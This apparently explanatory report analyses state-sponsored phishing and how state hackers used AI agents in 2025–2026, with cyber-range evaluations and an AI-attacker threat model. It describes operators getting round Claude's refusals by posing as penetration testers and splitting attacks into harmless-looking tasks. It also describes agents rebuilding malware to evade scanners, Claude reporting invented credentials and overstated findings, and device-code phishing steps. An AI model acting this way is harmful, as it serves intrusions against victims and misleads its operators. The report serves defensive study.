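Such a rule would have been hard to apply at Safe, where running unfamiliar code was part of the developer's job. Safe could instead have had its developers test outside projects on a computer with no access to its live website. The malicious project would still have run, but the thieves would have found no cloud sessions there to take over.

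### Limiting the damage after entry

Separating networks gave only limited protection in Ukraine and at the Democratic committees, because some employees could cross between them by VPN, and so could intruders with those employees' logins. At Bangladesh Bank, the intruders reached the SWIFT server through the bank's own network. If no office computer had been able to connect to that server, they would have needed another route, perhaps through a person who used it. Stricter separation at Sony might have kept the wiping software from spreading between offices in different countries, but it would not have protected files on servers the intruders had already reached.

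Monitoring rarely blocks the entry, although Lockheed Martin's analysts caught the phishing emails in time. More often, defenders have to notice the intruders before the intruders finish. Defenders had about a year at Bangladesh Bank but only two days in Podesta's case. There is no sign that anyone at Sony noticed the repeated connections to a Chinese address at the time, and RSA reportedly did not act at once on the alerts it had. Organizations therefore need someone who is watching and has the authority to disconnect a system on incomplete evidence.

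A second check on payments helps only when the intruders are after money. Bangladesh Bank and Bybit each had one, and the thieves defeated both by altering what the staff saw. A useful second check has to use a separate device and separate information. The New York Fed could have checked unusual orders by calling a known number at Bangladesh Bank and reading out the recipient's name. Rivas and colleagues suggest an independent check against fixed rules, which could have rejected the false transaction at Bybit. Neither measure would have kept the intruders out, but each could have prevented most or all of the loss.

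### From attachments to conversation

In the RSA and Ukrainian cases, the malicious file came with the email. Some state groups now begin with a message that contains nothing harmful and wait for a reply. *Hallucinating Credibility*, a report published at the start of October 2026 by the email security company Proofpoint, described how a China-aligned group that Proofpoint calls TA419 used this method against US specialists in AI policy.

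The group has targeted think tanks, universities, law firms and defence contractors in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*. In February 2026 it posed as a senior employee of the AI company Anthropic and asked a think-tank analyst for comments on the military use of Anthropic's Claude models. From 8 July it impersonated Lynne Parker, a former senior White House science official, and later the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker.

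Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) reports that the July emails invited people to join an invented "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or contribute to a supposed Senate report on AI export controls and supply chains. Anyone who replied received a shortened link, supposedly to more information. The link led through a page with an automated visitor check to an imitation of Microsoft's file-storage service, OneDrive, that listed documents on the subject. Clicking a document opened what looked like a new browser window asking for a Microsoft login.

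The window was a picture drawn inside the page with a freely available tool. An attacker can put any address in its address bar, so a user who checks the address may see the right one. The page forwarded whatever the victim typed to Microsoft, which would accept the password and one-time code as genuine. The hackers could watch the login live, and their software chose "Keep me signed in" to make the stolen session last longer. Security companies call this an adversary-in-the-middle attack.

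A passkey would have protected against the fake page, because the real browser checks a page's web address before using a passkey, and this address was not Microsoft's. ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* reports that Proofpoint recommends "phishing-resistant, origin-bound authentication such as passkeys", where "origin-bound" means tied to the web address.

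Starting with a conversation helps the sender in several ways. The invitation contains no malicious link or file for a spam filter to find, and a person who has replied expects to hear more. Fewer people see the fake page, so fewer can report it. A conversation takes more of the sender's time than sending one email to many people, although AI models can now write much of it.

Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets in the campaign, at a handful of organisations, according to Reuters' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*. One target, the former White House official Alex Engler, told Reuters that the email from "Parker" had "felt slightly, nebulously off". He asked others in his field and discovered that the sender was an impostor. RBC-Ukraine's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* reports that analysts have found no confirmed break-in. It also mentions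 a malicious document in the later messages, but fuller accounts describe a login page instead.

Proofpoint based its attribution on the group's malware, servers, domains and choice of targets. This evidence is indirect, as in most of the earlier cases, and outsiders cannot check all of it. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

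As in Podesta's case, the hackers in TA419 may mainly want the mailbox, though other groups may make further use of such access. Citizen Lab's *Tall Tales* describes another phishing operation, aligned with the Chinese government's interests, whose operators probably only break into email accounts. The researchers think other groups carry out the surveillance and the attacks on devices.

Attackers still use malicious files as well as conversation. In a malware campaign that Proofpoint observed from July 2025, another China-aligned group, TA415, invited specialists on US-China relations to a supposed closed-door briefing. *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) reports a larger operation that Cisco Talos traced across eight Asian countries between September 2025 and July 2026. Talos found about 350 compromised machines. Most victims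 had first received phishing emails and decoy documents meant to make them reply, click a link or download a malicious file.

Hackers outside China also pose as experts, and the tactic is not new. The law firm Paul Hastings notes that Iranian hackers pose as journalists and scholars, sometimes writing as several people in the same conversation, and that a North Korean group has posed as reporters seeking comment to approach academics.

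### A failure of people or of design

Companies often describe phishing as human error, and people can stop it. Engler did so without special software. The Clinton campaign's training may also have reduced clicks on links sent to its work accounts.

The six cases give little support to the idea that more careful employees would have been enough to prevent the intrusions. Podesta's staff asked the IT team about the email, as training advises, and were told it was legitimate. Bybit's signers followed a procedure that required three people to agree. RSA's employee carelessly took a message out of the junk folder, but then only opened a spreadsheet on a work computer. Even a 2% error rate gives the sender a good chance of success, as the calculation for 26 recipients shows. A company that punishes people for clicking gives them a reason to hide it, and may lose its earliest warning of an attack.

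In every case except Podesta's, the intruders also needed weaknesses that the deceived person had not created, such as a VPN protected only by a password or a SWIFT server reachable from the bank's other computers. System design therefore explains more of the damage than one person's mistake. People made those design decisions too, often for good reasons, since employees need to work remotely and developers need to run code. But a company can fix a bad VPN setting once for everyone, while it has to train every new employee and keep reminding the old ones.

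The argument for design is weaker when the attacker wants information that the victim can give away. Someone who believes in a false advisory committee may send it a draft or describe a private meeting, and a login key cannot prevent that. Proofpoint advises likely targets to treat unexpected invitations about their subject as a possible pretext and to check them through another channel. If Engler had replied to the email to ask whether it was genuine, his question would have gone to the impostor.

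## How state hackers have used AI since 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its AI model Claude to do most of the technical work in an espionage campaign. Until then, most reports of hackers using AI had been about preparation, such as writing phishing emails, fixing code and looking up software flaws. This group used AI agents, models that plan many steps and use software tools to carry them out with little human direction.

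### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002. The company noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days investigating it and closing accounts. The hackers had targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and did not name the victims.

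The group built its system around Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write software and run commands. An operator entered a target. The system then split the attack into small tasks, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked harmless by itself. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, so the operators also claimed to work for legitimate security companies testing their clients' defences.

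Anthropic calls this "social engineering" of the model, and it is the only deception the company describes. The agents got into the victims' networks by exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic does not mention phishing.

In one example, the agents scanned a target, found a flaw that let outsiders make a server send requests for them, and wrote and tested code to exploit it. After the operator read the results and approved the attack, the agents entered the network and explored it. The agents worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another example, the agents spent two to six hours in a database. They logged in with stolen credentials, copied account details, created a hidden account for later use and sorted the data by its intelligence value. The operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing and approving what to take. By then the agents had downloaded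 the results, so the operator may have been deciding mainly what to keep.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases the figure on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but does not explain how it counted. In each of the two examples, the operator's share of the time was at most about 14%, which is consistent with the estimate. But Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so the estimate may leave out any work the group did without it, such as choosing targets or building parts of its system.

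Claude often overstated its findings, reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic does not say how many of the unsuccessful intrusions failed because of these errors.

Critics objected to how little evidence Anthropic had published. Security companies usually release indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses, domains and file fingerprints, so that other organisations can search their own networks for the same intruders. Anthropic's report has none, and it gives no reasons for blaming China. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since the report urges defenders to adopt AI and mentions that the company's own investigators used Claude. But Anthropic also admitted that spies had misused Claude for real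 intrusions and that Claude had made things up. The campaign probably took place much as described, but the attribution to China and the 80 to 90% figure depend on Anthropic's word.

### Malware rebuilt until scanners missed it

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a campaign by a group it calls GTG-20006. Anthropic considers the evidence "consistent with" public reporting on Midnight Blizzard (APT29), the Russian group that the US government blames for the SolarWinds operation. One operator was a Russian speaker who used the name "JackPoterz".

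The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The targets included ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and companies that make military drones or their parts.

Antivirus products recognise much malware by features of its code. Spies have usually used an implant until defenders learned to recognise it, and then had to spend time and money on a new one. GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. If a product did, the agents changed the code and rebuilt the program until it went undetected. The group then put the malware on disposable servers for use in attacks.

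Anthropic argues that such a group could, "at least in theory", get around new detections faster than defenders can produce them. It does not report how often the rebuilt programs went unnoticed on victims' computers. An implant that passes a scanner can still be detected by what it does when it runs. Rewriting the code also would not have hidden the reused internet address that helped expose the intruders at Lockheed Martin.

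The group automated much of its phishing too. AI agents researched and registered domains, set up servers, sent emails and watched for signs that a victim's computer had been infected. The operator stepped in mainly to revise the written instructions the agents followed.

The group mainly got in through device code phishing. Many services let people log in on a device without a keyboard, such as a television, by typing a short code from its screen into the real login page on a phone or computer. The attacker starts this process for his own device and persuades the victim to enter the code. When the victim logs in, the service gives the attacker's device access to the account. A hardware key does not stop this, because the victim is logging in at the service's real web address. The group took mail from at least eight organisations this way, including a national prosecutor's office. It also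 used AI to register its own devices with victims' organisations to keep its access.

The group also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and sent guests to pages with ClickFix lures, which tell visitors to run a command to fix a supposed problem. The command installs malware. The hackers could use data stolen from the hotels' systems to look for guests connected with Ukraine.

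This account has more outside support than the one about GTG-1002. Microsoft had described the hotel method in July 2026, and Anthropic named the malware and published indicators of compromise. But outsiders cannot see Claude's logs, so the claims about which tasks the agents did come from Anthropic alone. Anthropic does not say what percentage of the work the agents did in this campaign.

The same report covers Chinese-speaking operators, probably in the city of Changsha, who targeted about fifty organisations. Two were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a job in offensive hacking. They had agents search the software of network appliances for unknown flaws around the clock, and one process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. If many of these were real, AI may be making it easier to obtain a zero-day, which was perhaps the hardest part of the RSA attack. Anthropic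 calls the operation espionage but does not connect the operators to a government agency. Their hands-on intrusions were all against victims in China, which is unusual for foreign espionage.

### GreyVibe's unclear link to the Russian state

In May 2026 the Finnish security company WithSecure published a report on GreyVibe, a Russian-speaking group that has attacked targets in Ukraine and others connected with it since at least August 2025. WithSecure does not make the AI models the group used, so it inferred their use from what the hackers left behind.

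WithSecure describes five sets of lures and attributes three of them to GreyVibe without reservation. The group sent emails posing as a Kyiv city official, an energy company and the emergency service. It briefly used ClickFix pages disguised as security checks. It also built websites for fake adult clubs and posed as women on Telegram to win the trust of Ukrainian men, including soldiers, and send them to the sites. A later version of the sites offered live calls that could record the victim's voice and video. The other two sets, fake drone charities and a fake login page for a Russian military system, are closely connected with the group, but WithSecure still tracks the charities separately.

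GreyVibe used AI to make images and websites for its lures, to write and disguise malware, and to generate commands for infected computers. WithSecure found signs that the group used ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the image generator Ideogram. It considers the evidence of systematic use strong, but has only moderate confidence that the group used AI to write several of the programs that disguise its malware.

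GreyVibe probably wrote one of its implants, LegionRelay, with AI help. Design flaws in the implant exposed part of its control system, which let WithSecure watch the hackers' activity for an extended period. WithSecure rates the group's skill as low to moderate and thinks AI helped make up for abilities the group lacked. AI may have helped the hackers build their own implant without giving them the skill to notice its flaws.

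WithSecure has high confidence that GreyVibe's activities serve Russian state interests. The operators kept Moscow working hours and collected information that would help Russia in the war. But they also installed cryptocurrency-mining software on a few victims' machines and uploaded their test malware to public scanning sites, habits more typical of criminals. WithSecure thinks current or former criminals may be involved and calls the group's exact relationship to the Russian state unclear, so GreyVibe is weak evidence of how state hackers work.

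### Everyday use by state groups

Google can see how people use Gemini and can draw on Mandiant's investigations. Most of the state groups in the September 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* seem to have used AI as an assistant for separate tasks, although the edition is subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy".

According to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, a Chinese group called Basin Castle used AI models to research important targets, draft and translate lures, write malware and fix commands that failed inside a victim's network. The Iranian group APT42 used AI models to find email addresses and adapt lures to local languages. Another Chinese group, APT24, used Gemini throughout its attacks and to write propaganda. Google found one Chinese group experimenting with an automated system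 for breaking into a network and working inside it.

The report's example of a highly automated attack involved a suspected criminal. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes how the suspect broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then used AI agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours.

The antivirus company ESET reached a similar view from its own research between April and September 2026. Its head of threat research, Jean-Ian Boutin, said state groups had used AI mainly to speed up laborious tasks such as developing malware and building lure websites, according to Newsbeast's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στο οπλοστάσιο των ομάδων κυβερνοκατασκοπείας*. Anthropic also warns that its cases were chosen because they were notable and are not typical. Campaigns run largely by AI agents were probably still rare among state groups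 in the summer of 2026.

In November, Google described how suspected North Korean hackers had used AI in a scheme much like the fake-recruiter ones described earlier. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that they approached people at cryptocurrency companies through fake recruiter profiles, whose photos carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that identifies AI-generated images. The hackers led their targets to false meeting sites and got them to run "diagnostic" scripts. Once inside a company, they spread malware by changing settings files in its code repositories so that a backdoor would download when employees started Claude Code.

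### ARTEX

The groups in Anthropic's reports had built their own systems to direct the agents. By the autumn of 2026, state hackers could instead download ARTEX, a program for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to try to break into its network. A Chinese engineer using the name "Autumn-27" published it in July 2026. The operator sets a goal and chooses an AI model, and agents plan and carry out the attack. The engineer withdrew the code in October because it was being misused, but copies still circulate.

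CrowdStrike found that the Chinese espionage group Vapor Panda had begun using ARTEX on 17 October. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days, including foreign ministries, telecoms providers, and US defence and semiconductor companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers had been active inside nine organisations, where they installed a backdoor. It also told CyberScoop that about 140 targets had been compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), but that number includes intrusions in which it has only moderate confidence.

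A CrowdStrike executive said the agents could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 for a person at a keyboard. Agents also try many things that fail, so this rate is a better measure of activity than of progress. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's finding that the agents pursued several routes at once and switched when one failed. CrowdStrike thinks this probably lets one operator attack more targets than by hand.

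Microsoft observed another Chinese group, Storm-0940, using ARTEX to try passwords on Microsoft 365 accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that the attempts produced more than 151,000 failed logins, at up to 2,900 a minute, and that the group gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. In November Microsoft named six groups that had adopted ARTEX, including Salt Typhoon, which spied on phone companies, and two groups linked to North Korea.

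Some of the most alarming reports about ARTEX provide little evidence of how states use it. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* mentions thefts of data from the CIA and two other US intelligence agencies in which the attackers apparently used ARTEX, but nobody has publicly identified the attackers.

### What AI has done at each stage

The table includes GreyVibe and other groups whose link to a state is unproven.

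| Stage | What AI has done | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researched people, scanned networks and listed weak points | Good: Anthropic, Google and Microsoft each observed it |
| Lure | Drafted and translated messages, made photos and websites, sent emails | Good for writing and images, from Google, ESET and WithSecure; automated sending by a state group rests on Anthropic |
| Entry | Found and exploited flaws, tried passwords | Good: CrowdStrike and Microsoft support Anthropic's claim that agents can do this |
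| Malware | Wrote and disguised implants; rebuilt them after detection | Good for writing; the automatic rebuilding rests on Anthropic |
| Lateral movement | Mapped networks, tested stolen credentials, took over administrators' accounts | Good: CrowdStrike recovered transcripts, and the Russian security company Kaspersky described a similar case |
| Analysis of stolen data | Sorted files by intelligence value | Thin: mostly Anthropic's reports |

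The evidence is strongest when companies that see different parts of an attack agree. An AI company can read the instructions hackers give its model but may not see what happened to the victim, while a security company can see the victim's machines but often has to guess whether a person or a model typed the commands. In the case of Vapor Panda, CrowdStrike recovered both the operator's instructions and traces from victims. But CrowdStrike has a commercial interest, because it sells security software and one instruction it publicised told the agents to find Windows computers without that software.

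Evidence from AI companies may become harder to get. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports the FBI's finding that hackers using ARTEX mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, which were cheap and showed no visible restrictions when hackers presented the work as a penetration test. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations* notes that this frees hackers from the safeguards of models such as Claude. When hackers run a model on their own machines, no AI company has a record of their prompts or an account to close.

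Google, ESET and WithSecure describe how hackers make lures with AI. The published accounts do not show that these lures deceive more people, because they do not compare how many people fell for AI-written and human-written messages.

### The work people kept

Human operators still chose the targets in the state campaigns. In the GTG-1002 campaign, they also approved each move from scanning to attack, the use of stolen passwords to reach other systems, and the final choice of data to steal. GTG-20006's operator seems to have intervened less and worked mainly on the AI agents' instructions.

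Vapor Panda's operator stepped in when a decision was needed and supplied information the agents lacked. For an attack on a Greek government body, he gave them a 2022 copy of its mail server's directory, which contained authentication keys that had probably not changed since. The agents used the keys to forge an administrator's login and read mailboxes. They found VPN settings in a user's sent mail and combined them with a key from another leak to get into the internal network. The agents did the technical work, but they relied on material stolen years earlier, which the operator recognised as useful.

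Kaspersky described a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America in which people also did the break-in themselves. They entered through a database server, explored for about a day, and waited two weeks before installing a program that took commands from an AI model on their own server. Three to four days later, they controlled the network's main administrator accounts. Kaspersky thinks the operators spoke Chinese but did not link them to a known group.

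Google reported in November that it had seen hackers automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". Its evidence was a server whose AI agents compared web applications before and after a patch, worked out what the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it. Comments on the server were in Russian, and the operator seemed interested in French media and education websites, but Google did not link the operator to a state. The claim covers only one stage of an attack, and Google's Rohit Nambiar said there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

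Human hackers have also remained better than AI agents at staying hidden. When Midnight Blizzard guessed passwords to get into Microsoft in 2023, it limited the number of attempts to avoid notice, whereas Storm-0940's agents produced thousands of failed logins a minute. By default, ARTEX doesn't try to hide its activity. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote on 24 November that such tools "trade stealth for speed", which doesn't suit spies who want to stay in a network for years. The agency expects this to change if developers build future tools for stealth, and GTG-20006 was already using agents to keep its implants from being detected.

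## What the division of labour implies for an AI attacker

Some state hackers have already handed much of their technical work to AI agents, and the six phishing cases suggest an argument that attackers may soon need even fewer people:

1. An intrusion that begins with phishing takes two skills, deceiving people and doing the technical follow-through.
2. One AI system may have both skills, and its operator can run many copies of it at once.
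3. States needed staffed units mainly because few people have these skills and each person can do only so much work.
4. One AI system could therefore do alone what used to take a staffed unit.

The conclusion depends on the claim about why states needed units, which is easy to overlook. An AI attacker that can break into any network still needs someone to make use of what it steals.

### What the units did

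The cases support the claim that the intruders needed two skills, but the skills were not split between separate groups of people. According to the 2018 US indictment, one GRU department handled phishing and intrusion, and another developed the implant. The accounts that the FBI traced in the Sony case show no clear division.

Deception was also the smaller part of the work in most cases. An AI system that could do only the work that follows a lure would replace most of such a unit, far more than one that could only write lures. For some targets it would need no lure, since other state groups got in through flaws in mail servers and routers.

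### AI and deception

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) measured how many of 101 people, recruited at and around universities, clicked the link in a phishing email. The researchers divided the participants at random into four groups. One group got an ordinary spam message, adapted until email programs let it through, and 12% clicked. Another got an email by human experts offering a place in a research project, and 54% clicked. For the other two groups, an AI tool searched the web for information about each participant and wrote a personal email. Of these participants, 54% clicked when the tool worked alone and 56% when a person could intervene.

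These figures do not establish that AI equalled the experts. Each group had only about 25 people, so the AI tool's true rate, measured at 54%, could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 73%. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, while the tool tailored each one. A click also gives an intruder little if the victim doesn't then enter a password on the linked page.

The trial used models from 2024, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Heiding and colleagues noted that a year earlier, AI had needed human help to match experts. Later work includes *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), which evaluates personalised pretexts in AI-written spear phishing.

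Some state groups now converse with a target before they send a link, and newer research has compared how well AI and people persuade in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In the first experiment, participants discussed a British policy question by text with an AI model or a person, and rated their agreement before and after. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the questions and prepared for about eight hours each. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional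 canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

Much of the AI models' advantage over the debaters came from how much they wrote. The models replied almost instantly, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, they did no better than debaters given extra coaching.

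A hacker posing as a busy official cannot answer every message with 300 words in under a second, so an AI would lose most of this advantage in phishing. But an AI that only matched coached elite debaters would still be far more persuasive than the known lures in the six cases had to be, and one operator could use it to hold many conversations at once. The experiments measured opinions and donations, so they do not show how often people would run a program or hand over a password.

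### AI and follow-through

AISI tests models' technical ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The model has to reach a protected database and copy data from it. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), this takes 32 steps, including stealing credentials and moving between machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

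Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that an early internal version of the model and a much stronger later one had the same name, which confused people who compared results.

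Luck could explain much of the difference between three successes and six, since each version had ten attempts. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before.

Both of these simulations begin after the intruder has gained access to the network, so they test only follow-through. AISI also planted a route through The Last Ones for the model to find, but its hardest range, Zero Energy, has none. AISI built Zero Energy with the US security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The model starts without a login and has to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in a fictional company's research network.

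AISI announced on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that the two OpenAI models had solved its Zero Energy cyber range in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had spent five months building the range and had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

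### What a simulated network leaves out

The Last Ones has no defenders, and models face no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines, but nobody watched the alerts. AISI also had to switch off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation. A router setting gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they had less to do than an outsider who begins from the internet.

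The range has no real users either, so there was nobody to deceive or to notice a cursor moving by itself. A real company also has old systems that few of its staff understand and services that outside firms run. These could confuse an agent or give it more ways in.

The simulations also end earlier than the real intrusions did. A model solves Zero Energy when it gains administrative control of the research systems, whereas the intruders at Bangladesh Bank and in Ukraine still had to learn how to use the systems they had reached. Cooling Tower comes closest to this kind of work, but *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which introduced it, lists only seven steps. That is a small part of what the attack on three Ukrainian electricity distributors involved.

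Some of the differences may make the simulation harder than real life. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. AISI had disabled the safeguards that the public versions have, so its results show what the models can do without them.

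None of these tests combined phishing with the later stages of an attack. OpenAI's safety rules come closer to describing a complete attacker. According to *Path to Astra*, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level of cyber risk if it can either develop working zero-days for many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish when given only a general goal. OpenAI has placed GPT-6 Astra at this level. Because meeting either condition is enough, the rating alone does not show that the model can run a whole operation, and neither condition requires it to deceive anyone.

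### Which improvement helps the attacker more

An invented example adds follow-through to the earlier calculation of how likely a lure is to deceive at least one recipient. If n people at one organisation each have a chance p of falling for the lure, and the follow-through then succeeds with a chance f, the chance of the whole attack succeeding is

P = f × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

The table starts from p = 5% and f = 10%. All the numbers are made up.

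| | 30 recipients | 1 recipient |
|---|---|---|
| p = 5%, f = 10% | 7.9% | 0.5% |
| Lures twice as good (p = 10%) | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Follow-through twice as good (f = 20%) | 15.7% | 1.0% |

With thirty recipients, the attacker already has a 79% chance of deceiving at least one of them, so better lures can add little. Better follow-through doubles the overall chance of success however many recipients there are. With only one recipient, the two improvements are worth the same.

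Better lures also let the attacker email fewer people, which leaves fewer who might report the email. At p = 10%, the attacker reaches the same 79% with 15 recipients instead of 30.

Like the earlier calculation, the formula treats the recipients as independent, which is doubtful because one spam filter may stop all thirty emails. If all thirty people react alike, the attacker gets only one real chance, and the right-hand column applies. Real organisations fall between full independence and this extreme, so the formula overstates the benefit of writing to many people and understates the benefit of a better lure. It also treats every victim as equally useful, although an administrator's login would raise f far more than a purchasing clerk's.

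Running many copies of an AI system lets an attacker target more organisations. If the chance of success is 7.9% at each one, an attacker who tries 100 similar organisations can expect about eight successes. This suits thieves who will steal from any organisation, or spies like Vapor Panda who attack many at once. It helps less when the attacker wants something only one organisation has, such as RSA's SecurID data. Repeated attempts on one victim also teach its defenders what to look for, as happened at Lockheed Martin.

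### What states had besides skill

The intruders in the six cases also had money. The GRU paid for servers and domains with bitcoin, and the North Korean group kept people working on the Bangladesh Bank attack for a year. AI greatly lowers this cost if $168 is anywhere near the price of breaking into a real network. A large budget still helps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress* found that models got further through the simulated attacks the more computing they used, with no sign of levelling off. The gains were logarithmic, so each further step takes a multiple of the previous budget.

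Some of the spending had nothing to do with computers. The Bangladesh Bank thieves needed people who could open bank accounts and move cash through casinos. An AI system could write to such people and perhaps pay them, but it would depend on them as the thieves did. Stealing cryptocurrency removes part of this dependence, though the thieves still have to turn it into ordinary money somewhere.

Servers and false identities look easier to automate, and GTG-20006 already used agents to set up its servers. Accounts that look genuine take longer, because providers may ask for a phone number or proof of identity, and a new profile with no history makes people suspicious. The group that attacked Sony had accounts that were years old.

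A computer program does not get bored, but in a long intrusion it would also have to keep paying for servers and stay quiet when it had nothing useful to do. The models' median runs on Zero Energy lasted between 15 and 43 hours, which is too short to show how an agent would behave in an espionage operation that lasts more than a year.

States also protected their hackers from arrest. A criminal who runs an AI attacker from a country that cooperates with American prosecutors has no such protection. The company that hosts the AI system can also close the user's account, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002.

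Open-weight models remove that control. AISI found that these models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Haigh expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027. That date is uncertain because AISI's estimate for simulated networks, about seven months, rests on fewer tests than its estimate for short tasks.

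A state therefore provided more than skill and staff. The argument goes further than the evidence, which supports only the conclusion that a few people with money, a safe place to work and a capable model may be able to do what took a larger unit. It is much less clear that the model could do this without those people.

### If ordinary lures already work

One objection is that AI deception hardly matters, because dull emails have been good enough for fifteen years. The invented example largely supports this objection for an attacker who can write to thirty people.

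Other plans depend on deceiving one particular person, such as the developer at Safe, or several people at once. If an attacker has to deceive three people separately, and each lure works with probability p, the chance that all three work is p × p × p, so doubling p makes success eight times as likely. The Bybit thieves avoided this by altering the one page that all three signers relied on. Phishing-resistant authentication may also make skill in deception more valuable, because it blocks fake login pages and leaves attackers to talk employees or help desks into letting them in.

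The objection also applies to only half of the argument. If old lures still work, an attacker can use them with AI handling the steps that follow, and lose very little.

### If defenders have AI too

Defenders can use the same models. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and flagged no genuine ones. But the test included only 18 genuine emails, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in ten, which no company could tolerate in its daily mail.

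AI can also find a network's weaknesses before an intruder does. AISI describes a cloud system in which an ordinary user could reach other people's data by combining five steps. Its engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed this, but one model found it for less than £150, about what GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy cost. The defender has the advantage of knowing the system and being able to search it openly, as often as it likes.

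However, organisations still have to fix the weaknesses that are found. Haigh wants them to do so within hours, but by Verizon's count they had not fully fixed most of the flaws known to be exploited. Well-run companies may come out ahead, but attackers can still reach them through their suppliers, as they did with Bybit and very nearly did with Lockheed Martin. AI defence would have to reach weaker firms too to cancel out the attackers' gain.

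### If long operations get noticed

The best-supported objection is that follow-through takes time, and an intruder can be caught on any day in the network. Suppose defenders have a 1% chance of noticing an intruder each day, which is again an invented number. The intruder would have about an 84% chance of going unnoticed for the 17 days that the Bybit theft took, but less than a 3% chance for a year.

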